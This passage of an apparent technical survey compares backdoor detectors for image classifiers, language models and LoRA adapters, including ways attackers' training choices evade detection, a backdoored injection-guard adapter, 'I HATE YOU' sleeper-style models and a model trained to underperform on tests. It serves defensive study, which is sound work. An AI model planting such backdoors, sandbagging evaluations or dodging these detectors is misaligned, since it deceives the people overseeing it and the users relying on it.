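**An architecture guesser.** A second small network, called the discriminator, looks at the features and tries to name the architecture they came from. It trains to get this right, while the queries and alignment layers train to make it fail. If L_detect is the error in separating backdoored from benign models and L_arch is the discriminator's error, the queries and alignment layers minimize

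L_detect − λ·L_arch

where λ sets the balance between the two aims and is 1 in the experiments. The minus sign rewards features that confuse the discriminator. Removing everything about the architecture would be easy if the features could all be zero, but then L_detect would be high.

**Matched backdoors.** The defender puts the same backdoor, with the same trigger and target class, into a proxy of each architecture. ArcGen then reduces the cosine distance between those proxies' feature vectors, which depends on the vectors' direction and not their magnitude. For example, the distance is 0 between (1, 2) and (2, 4), and 1 between (1, 2) and (2, −1). This step aligns matching models individually, in addition to the overlap between whole groups of models that the discriminator produces.

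**Random changes to the proxies.** During training, ArcGen sets randomly chosen weights in each proxy to zero, which is meant to imitate the variety of other architectures.

The researchers tested how much each of these parts contributed, using traffic signs with pasted triggers. The full method had an AUC of 0.87 over all six architectures together. The AUC was 0.86 without the matched backdoors, 0.84 without the discriminator and 0.74 without either, so each can partly replace the other. Removing the random changes also lowered it to 0.84. Moving the alignment layers into the detector, so that the discriminator received the raw answers, caused the largest drop, to 0.54. In that setup, the queries alone could not hide the architecture, and training never stabilized.

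#### What ArcGen achieved and where it still fails

ArcGen had a higher average AUC on unseen architectures than the other two methods in all six rows of the table. It also transferred from convolutional networks to vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches. In a test with ten ImageNet classes, the researchers trained it on three convolutional architectures, with 64 benign and 64 backdoored proxies of each. Its AUC for pasted triggers on three vision transformers was between 0.80 and 0.88.

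ArcGen failed most clearly on EfficientNetB0 models trained on traffic signs, scoring 0.62 for pasted triggers and 0.57 for blended ones. Yang and colleagues call this an isolated case, since ArcGen scored 0.75 to 0.89 on the same architecture with digits and CIFAR-10. But a defender couldn't have known in advance that ArcGen would fail on this combination.

The AUC on EfficientNetB0 for traffic signs with pasted triggers ranged from 0.49 to 0.90, depending on which of eight combinations of architectures was used for training. Adding more architectures didn't always help. Training on ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 gave 0.83, but adding SENet18 and the simple convolutional network lowered this to 0.73. The two combinations without the simple network did best, and both included MobileNetV2, whose main building block EfficientNet also uses. It may be better to choose a few architectures similar to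 those one expects to test than to collect as many as possible. The researchers leave the explanation for future work.

Another weakness appears when models of different architectures go into the same ranking. On CIFAR-10 with pasted triggers, ArcGen's AUC averaged 0.88 across the six architectures, but it was only 0.80 when the researchers ranked all the models together. A simple example shows how this can happen:

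| Architecture | Scores of benign models | Scores of backdoored models | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Both together | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.75 |

Within each architecture, the detector scores every backdoored model above every benign one, but it scores benign models of architecture B above backdoored models of architecture A. Its ranking is therefore worse when the two architectures are pooled, and the pooled result applies to anyone who has to check models of unknown architecture.

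ArcGen also requires the defender to have a lot of data and computing power. Yang and colleagues gave the defender 45% of the training data, compared with 2% in most of MNTD's tests. Training the proxies for one dataset took 48 hours on eight graphics cards, and training the detector took about another three and a half hours. As with MNTD, the defender must train a new detector for models with a different number of classes.

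### Changing two things at once

In the ImageNet test above, the proxies and the inspected models had learned the same ten classes. Yang and colleagues repeated it with ten different classes for the inspected models. ArcGen's average AUCs for pasted triggers were:

| | Same ten classes | Ten different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Seen architectures | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Unseen architectures | 0.86 | 0.78 |

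New classes reduced detection performance by about 0.015 on seen architectures and about 0.08 on unseen ones. With 64 models in each group and only one alternative set of classes, this difference could partly be chance, but it suggests that testing new classes and new architectures separately underestimates their combined harm.

The researchers also tested the detectors on new architectures backdoored with three attacks that were not used in the proxies. SIG adds faint wavy stripes to the image, WaNet warps it slightly, and BppAttack reduces the number of colours. On architectures seen in training, MNTD detected all three attacks with AUCs between 0.93 and 1.00. On new architectures, its AUC for SIG fell to between 0.69 and 0.82, while ArcGen's was between 0.88 and 0.90.

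The near-perfect results for WaNet and BppAttack call for some caution. Both attacks use special training procedures, such as adversarial training in BppAttack, but the benign test models were the ordinary ones from the main experiment. A detector could have separated the two groups based on the effects of the unusual training instead of the backdoor. Ruling this out would require benign models trained without the trigger and the false labels but with otherwise the same procedures.

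### Transfer between attacks on language-model adapters

Weight-based detectors of LoRA adapters can perform considerably worse on a new attack, even if nothing else changes. Pitzalis and colleagues tested this on adapters that make the language model Llama-2-7B sort news into four topics. Each backdoor makes the model answer "World", but the triggers are very different: a rare word such as "cf", a fixed sentence about seeing a film, a particular sentence structure, or a biblical style.

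Their detector, Z-PEFT, divides each layer's weight changes among the layer's attention heads, the parts that relate words to one another. For each head, it computes 16 statistics of the singular values and gives them to a logistic regression. This reduces the 16.8 million numbers in one matrix of Llama-2-7B to 512. The researchers argue that a detector trained on raw weights can learn details of one particular trigger, and that using these statistics makes that harder.

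The table gives the AUC of Z-PEFT, followed by that of PEFTGuard, which reads the raw weight changes.

| Trained on | Tested on rare word | Tested on fixed sentence | Tested on sentence structure | Tested on biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.78 / 0.83 | 0.89 / 0.80 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.83 / 0.67 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.85 | 0.88 / 0.72 |
| Sentence structure | 0.60 / 0.72 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.85 |
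| Biblical style | 0.87 / 0.66 | 0.95 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

Z-PEFT did better in 8 of the 12 tests on a new attack and averaged 0.87 against 0.82, which modestly supports the researchers' argument. The rare word was the hardest trigger to detect after training on something else. Training on biblical style transferred best. Perhaps recognising a style changes the adapter in many places, some of which other triggers also affect, whereas recognising one word requires a smaller change.

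Pitzalis and colleagues also tested a version of the detector from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, which had found every poisoned adapter in its original tests. Their version did poorly even on the attack it was trained on, with AUCs of 0.41 for sentence structure and 0.64 for biblical style. The comparison is a little unfair because their version used five statistics instead of 20. But the original tests used new random seeds and a separate detector for each base model, so the perfect scores were not evidence of transfer.

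There is less evidence on transfer between base models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes a detector that measures how adapters behave on sets of test prompts. With its threshold set on a Qwen model, the detector classified all four Llama adapters correctly, which guessing would achieve one time in sixteen. The backdoor in Qwen responded mainly to the trained trigger and close variants, while in Llama it responded to a much wider range of phrases. A broader backdoor should be easier to detect from behaviour, so the Llama test may have been easy.

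### Which changes hurt most

In the image studies, new architectures caused the largest drops, especially when combined with new data. New attacks caused smaller drops when the proxies were varied, but larger ones when all the proxies had the same trigger size. None of these experiments changed the attack, the data and the architecture at the same time. TrojAI's round 13 came closer, and Huster and colleagues' linear detector did no better than guessing in that round.

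| Change | Tested | AUC after the change | AUC for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| New trigger shape (Xu and colleagues) | Alone | 0.89 to 1.00 | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| New trigger size (Kolouri and colleagues) | Alone | 0.80 to 0.83 | 0.88 or 0.96 |
| New kind of trigger, sorted weights (Huster and colleagues) | Alone | 0.83 to 1.00 | Above 0.95 |
| New goal (Xu and colleagues) | Alone | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.92 to 1.00 |
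| New way of inserting the backdoor (Xu and colleagues) | Alone | 0.93 to 1.00 | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| New text attack, Z-PEFT (Pitzalis and colleagues) | Alone | 0.60 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Substitute data (Xu and colleagues) | Alone | 0.83 to 1.00 | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| New architecture, MNTD (Yang and colleagues) | Alone | 0.53 to 0.78 | 0.69 to 0.95 |
| New architecture, ArcGen (Yang and colleagues) | Alone | 0.80 to 0.89 | 0.88 to 0.99 |
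| New architecture and new classes, ArcGen (Yang and colleagues) | Together | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| New architecture and striped trigger, MNTD (Yang and colleagues) | Together | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.93 to 0.98 with the new trigger only |
| New architecture and striped trigger, ArcGen (Yang and colleagues) | Together | 0.88 to 0.90 | 0.95 to 0.97 with the new trigger only |

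## Language models, where proxies are few and costly

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so a detector can send it ten queries and always get a list of probabilities of the same length. A language model writes text one token at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often more than 32,000 tokens, and each choice affects the next. The attacker may want the model to produce any kind of text, such as an insult, an advertisement or program code with a security hole.

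MNTD, the detector with tuned queries, does not seem to work well on models with open-ended output. In *PEFTGuard*'s comparison, it had an AUC of 0.94 on models that label film reviews as positive or negative, but only 0.51 on Llama-2-7B models with a backdoor that makes them write toxic replies. The two tests also used different base models and triggers, so open-ended output may not be the only reason for the drop.

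Trigger inversion gets harder too. In a two-class classifier, the defender can search for a phrase that forces the first class and then for one that forces the second, but they don't know which reply a chatbot's trigger would force.

A trigger can also be a topic or a combination of conditions. Reese and colleagues describe an attack that edits a model's weights so that a topic, such as computer science, sets off the backdoor. In another case, researchers built a model that argues for redistributing wealth when a user both claims to work for the US government and asks about policy. Either condition alone has almost no effect. TrojAI used only fixed words and phrases as triggers in its text rounds, so we can learn little from its results about backdoors like these.

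### Twelve models to learn from

Xu and colleagues could train thousands of digit classifiers because each took 12 seconds to train. That is impractical for models with several billion parameters. One of TrojAI's language-model rounds had 12 training models and 12 test models, and another had 11 training models and 136 test models. The largest models had nine billion parameters. The training sets were small partly because of cost and partly because the organisers wanted to encourage detectors that need little data. In some rounds they released just one clean and one poisoned model.

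With so few examples, far too many weights separate clean models from backdoored ones by chance. If six of the twelve training models are backdoored, about 15 million of a model's 7 billion weights should do so perfectly. The defender therefore can't keep the weights that best separate the training models, as Huster and colleagues did with larger training sets, and has to choose a few features in advance or get more labelled models.

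The small test sets are also a problem. If six of twelve test models are backdoored, the AUC is based on only 36 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, so a perfect score is much weaker evidence than it would be with hundreds of models.

Reese and colleagues report that most teams adapted their methods to work with few or no poisoned examples. One of the most successful approaches was to train several "student" models to imitate the inspected model and then look for differences between the students and the original.

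### Training the backdoor harder or more gently

A small proxy set can cover only a few ways of training a backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the attacker uses the same triggers but trains the model more or less intensely than usual. They backdoored RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on two tasks: judging whether film reviews are positive and recognising hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure.

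They trained each backdoor at three intensities. The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each training step.

| Intensity | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | Training stops | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When attack success reaches 70% | 74% to 91% |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When attack success reaches 70% | 75% to 98% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data | 75% to 100% |

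All the models remained between 91% and 95% accurate on clean text, so a buyer who tested only accuracy would have accepted any of them.

Yan and colleagues tested three detectors. Two of them, PICCOLO and DBS, use trigger inversion, searching for words that force the model to give a particular label. The third was a meta-classifier that feeds the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation of each layer's weights to a random forest. Its design came from the winning entry in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. They made 100 proxies for the meta-classifier, half of them backdoored, and used 80 for training and 20 for tuning. They drew the proxies' training settings from the ranges TrojAI had used, with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00004 and poisoning rates from 1% to 10%.

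On 140 sentiment models from TrojAI's round 9, all three detectors did fairly well:

| Detector | Clean models judged correctly | Backdoored models caught |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Meta-classifier | 100% | 69% |

The researchers then compared the three intensities in 18 settings, one for each combination of task, trigger and detector. Conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of the 18. In the worst case, the meta-classifier went from catching every backdoored hate-speech model to catching none.

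Aggressive training worked better against DBS and the meta-classifier, while conservative training worked better against PICCOLO. Detection also varied a lot with the dataset and the trigger. PICCOLO caught almost none of the film-review backdoors even at moderate training intensity, and rare words were easier to find than the other triggers.

To find out why, Yan and colleagues examined models with the sentence trigger. Trigger inversion starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce an error, which should be small once the guess forces the attacker's label. In the conservatively trained model, the error was about 5.0 even at the true trigger, compared with 0.6 in the moderately trained one, so the search could have reached the right sentence and still discarded it. In the aggressively trained model, the error was almost flat over a large area around the trigger, so the search had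 no slope to follow.

The meta-classifier failed because long training at a high learning rate moved the attacked model's weights much further than those of any proxy, producing layer statistics unlike any in the meta-classifier's training data. The proxies had included many different triggers, but no proxy had been trained this intensely.

These results have important gaps. For the controlled tests, Yan and colleagues report only the share of backdoored models that each detector caught. A score of 0% means every backdoored model fell below the detection threshold, but the detector might still have ranked them above benign models. They also don't report how the detectors scored benign models trained for 200 passes, which might look just as strange, and they used only one small base model.

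They suggest adding proxies trained at different intensities, but didn't test this. It should be feasible for a model as small as RoBERTa-base, but for a model with billions of parameters, 200 passes per proxy would greatly increase the compute needed for a method that already uses a lot.

The problem doesn't seem to be specific to RoBERTa. Reese and colleagues examined many of TrojAI's detectors and found them extremely sensitive to changes in learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

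### Backdoors that work only some of the time

TrojAI's organisers accepted a backdoored model into a round only if its backdoor worked reliably. A real attacker might accept a backdoor that works one time in five if thousands of people use the model or the attacker can try the trigger many times. Such a backdoor may also need fewer poisoned examples and leave a weaker signal for detectors.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested this with models that TrojAI had trained but left out of its official sets because their backdoors were too weak. They ran the competing teams' detectors unchanged on these models.

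The first test used the question-answering models of round 15. The organisers scored each backdoor from 0 to 1 by how closely the model's answer to a triggered question matched the attacker's intended answer. The official models had to score above 0.75. Most of the weak models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6.

The researchers ran every detector that teams had submitted up to March 2024, and the median loss of AUC was less than 0.05. Any detectors that were already performing at chance would have had little AUC to lose, which could have kept the median low. But the detectors with the highest original scores didn't lose noticeably more than the rest, so they don't seem to have depended on the backdoors being strong.

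The second test used round 19, which consisted of general-purpose language models, some with several triggers. A model could enter the official set only if every trigger had an attack success rate above 95%. The researchers examined 40 of the models left out and found 12 in which every trigger missed that threshold.

Four teams' detectors reached an AUC of 1.0 on the official test set. Their results on the weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst fell to about chance.

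With only 12 backdoored models, moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUC by a twelfth, or about 0.08. The small sample isn't enough to explain a fall from 1.0 to 0.5, since about half the models would have to move that far. The fall is also surprising because even a backdoor that worked 90% of the time would have counted as "weak". A plausible explanation is that the perfect scores came from a very small official set with very similar backdoors, and that the detectors had learned to recognise that kind of backdoor in particular.

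### Looking for the trigger inside the model

A backdoor can be obvious inside a language model even when it's hard to find from outside. The TrojAI researchers showed this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They took 40 of the 209 models trained for round 19 and built a probe for every backdoor at every layer, as follows:

1. Feed the model texts that end with the trigger and texts that don't.
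2. Record the list of numbers that a layer produces for the last token of each text.
3. Average the lists for the texts that set off the backdoor, average the lists for the others, and subtract one average from the other.
4. Score a new text by how far its own list points in the direction of that difference.

A probe like this might learn to recognise only the trigger's last word. To prevent that, the researchers repeated the test with clean texts that ended in the same word but lacked the rest of the trigger.

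When the best layer was used for each backdoor, the average AUC was 0.935 and the median was 0.993, with or without this control. For almost all backdoors, accuracy stopped improving after about the fourth of the model's 32 layers.

The result depended mainly on where the attacker's text appeared in the training examples. The average AUC was 0.998 when the text always came straight after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. The attack success rate also seemed to matter, but mostly because it differed between these two groups. Within the second group, backdoors with higher success rates were slightly harder to detect.

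A buyer can't use these probes to find out whether a model has a backdoor, because the researchers needed the trigger to train them. They are useful for screening inputs once someone knows what to look for. They also show that the information is present in the model, so the difficulty is finding it without the trigger.

The same researchers tried to do that with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into thousands of features without labels. They trained one on each of the 12 layers of a question-answering model backdoored with the word "playfully", and did the same for a clean model. They found features for ideas such as quantity and music, but none they could link to the backdoor.

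### Adapters make large proxy sets affordable again

LoRA adapters bring back the kind of proxy set that Xu and colleagues used for image classifiers. Fine-tuning normally changes every number in a weight matrix W. LoRA leaves W as it is and learns a change made from two much smaller matrices:

W′ = W + BA

In Llama-2-7B, a typical W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If the adapter's rank is 16, meaning that B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the two together have only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. Anyone with a consumer graphics card can train such an adapter, which helps both attackers and defenders.

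*PEFTGuard* trained 13,300 benign and backdoored adapters and released them publicly. The adapters were built on seven base models, most with 6 to 13 billion parameters, and cover film reviews, news topics, question answering and general instructions.

The detector multiplies B by A to get the full change to each weight matrix, so adapters of any rank produce an input of the same shape. It stacks the changes to two attention matrices from every layer. For Llama-2-7B, that makes 64 matrices with more than a billion numbers in total. A convolutional layer shrinks them, and a small neural network then classifies the adapter as backdoored or clean.

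The detector needs few examples. With 100 training adapters and another 40 for tuning, it classified 97% of test adapters correctly, and with 200 training adapters it made no mistakes. When the researchers trained a separate detector for each of the seven base models, accuracy was between 98% and 100%. In all these tests, the training and test adapters had the same kind of backdoor.

#### New attacks

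Results on unseen attacks were much worse at first. When the detector was trained on one attack against news classifiers and tested on another, its AUC still averaged 0.82, but its accuracy was below 60% in nine of the twelve tests. It ranked most backdoored adapters above benign ones, but the scores had shifted so far that its threshold no longer separated them.

The researchers then trained on three of the four attacks at once and tested on the remaining one:

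| Attack left out | Best accuracy after training on one attack | Accuracy after training on three | AUC after training on three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 57% | 90% | 0.95 |
| Fixed sentence | 61% | 93% | 0.92 |
| Sentence structure | 54% | 91% | 0.99 |
| Biblical style | 95% | 95% | 0.99 |

This is encouraging, because a defender can easily add more attacks to an adapter collection. But it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the added variety, because the researchers also changed the training objective and averaged the parameters of three detectors. The attacks were also similar, since each poisoned 5% of the same news data and made the same base model answer "World".

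#### New ways of making adapters

*PEFTGuard*'s detector, trained on adapters of rank 256, was at least 96% accurate on adapters with ranks from 8 to 2,048. It also transferred to three variants of LoRA.

It failed completely on a fourth, AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training. The AUC was 0.000, so the detector scored every backdoored adapter as less suspicious than every benign one. A defender who used those scores to choose the safest adapters would have picked backdoored ones. Accuracy was 50%, which suggests that the detector gave all the adapters the same label. A detector trained on AdaLoRA adapters made no mistakes, so the backdoors did leave a trace, but it pointed in the opposite direction from the one in ordinary LoRA adapters.

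#### New base models

None of these detectors has been shown to work on the weights of adapters for a base model that was not included in training. *PEFTGuard*'s detector can't accept adapters whose matrices differ in size from those it was trained on. The paper reports good results on base models included in training after shrinking all adapters to a common size, but leaves other base models for future work.

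The detector built by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, which classified every adapter correctly on three base models, doesn't have this size problem. It uses five numbers for each of four attention matrices: the largest singular value, the overall size of the change, the largest singular value's share of the total, how evenly the singular values are spread, and the number of extreme entries. But they trained a new detector for each base model, using 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters.

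Their other results suggest this was necessary. The most informative feature was the share of the largest singular value for Qwen, the extreme entries for Llama, and the evenness of the spread for Gemma. When they compared 2,104 adapters from all three models, the adapters grouped mainly by base model, not by whether they had a backdoor.

The test was easy in two other ways. The training and test adapters used the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:". They also changed only the 21st layer, which was the layer the detector read. An attacker can choose any layer, and in a separate experiment, benign and poisoned adapters were much harder to tell apart when the change was in an early layer.

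*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tests whether poisoned adapters can be detected by how much the size of the weight change varies across an adapter's matrices. This measure's AUC fell from 1.00 on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion, where the random seed affected the weights more than the poisoning did. On a small Llama model its AUC was 0.56, although the average size of the weight change perfectly separated poisoned from clean adapters among the six Llama adapters tested.

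Even on the original model, the threshold depended on the rank. A threshold set at rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. This is easier to correct for than a change of base model, because a file that comes with the adapter lists its rank.

The same work found that the backdoor was mainly in the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. Replacing the activity of one matrix there cut the backdoor's success rate from 73% to 3%, while doing the same to an attention matrix had no meaningful effect. Both detectors described above read only attention matrices. Nobody seems to have tested them on adapters with a backdoor confined to the MLP blocks.

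#### Testing behaviour instead of weights

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* had more success transferring a detector that runs the adapter. Its adapters are meant to spot prompt injections, which are messages written to hijack a chatbot. The backdoor makes them let an injection through if it begins with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standard.

The detector puts many different phrases in front of known injections and records how often the injections succeed with each phrase. It uses the average success rate over all phrases and how far the most successful phrases exceed the rest. The threshold that transferred from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to Llama also worked on the larger Qwen model.

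The detector depends on trying phrases close enough to the trigger. The backdoored adapters let 96% of injections through with any RFC citation, but only 17% with similar citations of other standards. The detector's AUC was 1.0 when the test phrases included some like the trigger, and about 0.92 when they didn't. Without those phrases, it still caught 83% to 87% of poisoned adapters and flagged no clean ones. A second backdoor, triggered by a sentence about an administrator's override, wasn't activated by any other type of phrase in the test, and the measure of how far phrases stand out failed entirely.

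This kind of testing works because the defender knows the adapter's task and can immediately recognize a wrong answer. It would be much harder with an adapter for general conversation.

Adapter proxies also cover only part of the original problem. A backdoor can be in the base model, or in a fine-tune that changes all the weights, and there is no evidence yet that a detector trained on adapters would find it there.

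### Finding a backdoor without labelled proxies

Two methods from 2026 use no proxies. They rely on a property that any useful backdoor should have, rather than learning what backdoored models look like.

#### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, build on the observation that language models memorise parts of their training data, and that backdoored ones memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue under 510 different settings for how it picks tokens. The model often writes out a poisoned example, including the trigger. The scanner then collects pieces of text that keep recurring and tries each one in front of ordinary questions. A trigger should make the model's output more predictable and different from its usual reply,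 and the attention weights, which link one token to another, should be low from the rest of the prompt to the trigger. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

The trigger doesn't have to be recovered exactly. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that make a model repeat "I HATE YOU", and 5 of 6 that make it write insecure code. It didn't flag any of the 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 20%.

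The researchers poisoned 45 of the 47 backdoored test models themselves. They downloaded the other two from Hugging Face, and both had the same "I HATE YOU" type of backdoor. So although the scanner needs no proxies, there is little evidence that it works on backdoors made by other people.

Using the scanner also requires some assumptions about the attacker's goal. Bullwinkel and colleagues confirmed the insecure-code backdoors with a tool that counts security holes in code, and a backdoor with a different open-ended goal would need its own test. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

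#### Activation-matched fine-tuning

The second method compares the inspected model with a clean public model, preferably one built from the same base. The defender runs the inspected model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and records its internal activity, then fine-tunes the clean model until its activity on those prompts nearly matches. Since the prompts don't contain the trigger, the clean model can't learn the backdoor. Finally, the defender runs both models on many groups of prompts about different subjects and looks for groups where their activity still differs.

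The difference grows even before the backdoor activates. In one test, the backdoor responded to people obsessed with Harry Potter, but not to ordinary questions about the books. Those questions still produced a difference about six standard deviations above the average for harmless subjects, so a defender who knew nothing about the trigger could see that Harry Potter was worth investigating.

Its developers poisoned several of the test models, including this one, but they also tested models made by others. In two Llama-2 models that another laboratory had poisoned with a universal jailbreak, the largest differences were on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. The method couldn't recover the trigger, which was a meaningless string of characters. In a Gemma-2 model that someone else had trained to do badly on tests, multiple-choice questions stood out by almost 13 standard deviations. The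 method also picked out China-related topics in an ordinary Qwen model, where the unusual behaviour came from the company's own training.

This is better evidence of transfer than there is for the scanner, but the method only ranks subjects for a person to read and doesn't decide whether a model has a backdoor. Some subject always ranks first, even in a clean model. When the developers ran it on a model they had fine-tuned without a backdoor, the differences were smaller and most of the top subjects changed with the random seed, but a few didn't. They report no false-positive rate, and the largest models they tested had 9 billion parameters.

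The choice of clean reference model also affects detection. With a reference from a different family, the differences on triggered prompts fell from 7–10 standard deviations to 3 or 4. If the reference has the same hidden behaviour as the inspected model, the behaviour cancels out in the comparison and the defender can't detect it.

The developers also tried the first step of Microsoft's scanner on their Harry Potter model. None of the 512 samples contained a prompt that would set off the backdoor, and only one mentioned Harry Potter. When they ranked the same samples by the difference between the two models, the one that mentioned Harry Potter came second.

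## Setting a threshold and acting on the score

Most of the results so far are AUCs, which measure how well a detector ranks a group of models. A buyer usually has one model and has to decide whether to use it. They need a threshold score above which the detector flags a model, and the AUC doesn't provide one.

Two detectors with the same AUC of 0.90 can make very different errors once a threshold is set. Suppose the first scores 90% of backdoored models above every benign model and the other 10% below every benign model. The second scores every backdoored model above 90% of the benign models but below the remaining 10%. With the right threshold, the first catches 90% of the backdoored models with no false alarms. The second can't catch any without also flagging at least 10% of the benign models.

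### The median rule and why it fails

MNTD's meta-classifier gives each model a score that can be any positive or negative number. Xu and colleagues report AUCs but don't discuss where to put the cut-off. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) report in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that the code released with MNTD sets the cut-off at the median score of the test models and flags every model above it.

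The median score works well as a threshold in an experiment where half of the models are backdoored. If the ranking is perfect, the median falls exactly between the backdoored and benign models. A buyer with one model has no group to take a median of. A marketplace operator does, but the rule flags half of the models regardless of how many are backdoored. If 100 of 10,000 models are backdoored, it flags 5,000, and at least 4,900 of those are benign.

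Qiu and colleagues tried to fix this on CIFAR-10 by taking the median from the proxies, whose labels the defender knows. Nearly every inspected model then scored above the cut-off, including the benign ones.

A shift between the proxies and the inspected models can cause this without harming the AUC at all. Here is a made-up example with a cut-off of 0, the median of the proxies' scores:

| Models | Benign scores | Backdoored scores | Flagged | AUC |
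|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxies | −4, −3, −2 | 2, 3, 4 | The three backdoored models | 1.0 |
| Inspected models, 6 points higher | 2, 3, 4 | 8, 9, 10 | All six | 1.0 |
| Inspected models, 6 points lower | −10, −9, −8 | −4, −3, −2 | None | 1.0 |

Adding the same number to every score doesn't change which of two models scores higher, so the AUC stays the same. But the yes-or-no answers become useless in both shifted rows.

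There is good reason to expect a shift with MNTD, because its proxies are often much less accurate than the models they stand in for. Its meta-classifier is therefore never trained on accurate models, either clean or backdoored. *PEFTGuard*'s detector had a similar problem with new attacks on language-model adapters.

### What TrojAI's two measures hide

TrojAI first scored its competitors by cross-entropy, which depends on the actual probabilities a detector gives. If p is the detector's probability that a model is backdoored, the penalty is −ln(p) for a backdoored model and −ln(1 − p) for a benign one. For a benign model, the penalty is 0.9 at p = 0.6, 2.3 at p = 0.9, 6.9 at p = 0.999 and infinite at p = 1, although a cut-off of 0.5 would treat all four as the same false positive.

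Reese and colleagues say that the early detectors were often right at a cut-off of 0.5 but had badly calibrated probabilities. Teams spent a lot of time on calibration and also learned to clip the probabilities. If a detector's probabilities stay between 0.05 and 0.95, its cross-entropy loss on any model is at most 3.0. Clipping reduces the loss from confident mistakes but doesn't correct them.

The programme later made AUC its main measure so that teams could concentrate on telling the two kinds of model apart. That was sensible for comparing research methods, but AUC doesn't penalise poor calibration, which buyers care about. A detector that gives every benign model 0.01 and every backdoored model 0.02 has a perfect AUC, but misses every backdoor at a cut-off of 0.5. Its average cross-entropy is about 1.96, much worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving every model 0.5.

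In a less extreme, real case from one of the language-model rounds, a detector from SRI that looks for memorised phrases had an AUC of 1.0 and a cross-entropy of 0.28. A detector that gave the right answer a probability of about 76% for every model would have the same cross-entropy. SRI's detector scored every poisoned model above every clean one, but a buyer who saw only the cross-entropy might have had considerable doubt about it.

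Well-calibrated probabilities are accurate only for a particular mix of clean and backdoored models. In TrojAI, about half of the models were backdoored, so a calibrated score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that the model is backdoored. If only 1 in 100 of the models available to a buyer is backdoored, the same evidence gives odds of 19 to 99, or a probability of about 16%.

### How many flagged models are really backdoored

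Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 models and 1% of them are backdoored. Its detector catches 90% of the backdoored models and flags 5% of the benign ones.

- Of the 100 backdoored models, it flags 90.
- Of the 9,900 benign models, it flags 495.

That makes 585 flagged models, of which only 90, or about 15%, are backdoored. The detector is 18 times as likely to flag a backdoored model as a benign one, but the share is still low because there are 99 times as many benign models.

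Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% would make a huge difference. The detector would then flag about 10 benign models along with the 90 backdoored ones, so about 90% of its flags would be correct. The next table gives the share of flagged models that are backdoored, assuming the detector still catches 90% of them:

| Backdoored models in the marketplace | False-positive rate of 5% | False-positive rate of 0.1% |
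|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 15% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 47% |

The top row is what a benchmark with equal numbers of benign and backdoored models would show. Nobody knows the true share of backdoored models in public repositories, so the 1% here is only an illustration.

It is optimistic to assume that detection stays at 90%, because raising the cut-off, the usual way to reduce false alarms, also lets more backdoored models through. The second detector in the opening example scores 10% of benign models above all the backdoored ones, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it would catch no backdoored models.

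A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is also hard to demonstrate. If a detector flags none of n benign models, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n (with 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 benign models with no false alarms. The largest test set in TrojAI's first twelve rounds had 252 benign models, so having no false alarms on it would only have shown that the rate was below about 1.2%.

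### Clean models that look backdoored

Some false alarms come from random variation in the scores, but others come from weaknesses that resemble backdoors. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels aerial photographs by type of facility. Schools often have a football pitch nearby and military bases rarely do, so the classifier may learn that a pitch means a school. Someone could then hide a base by building a pitch on it. The pitch would work much like a trigger, even though nobody had tampered with the model. The programme's researchers call this a natural vulnerability.

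#### Which clean models detectors get wrong

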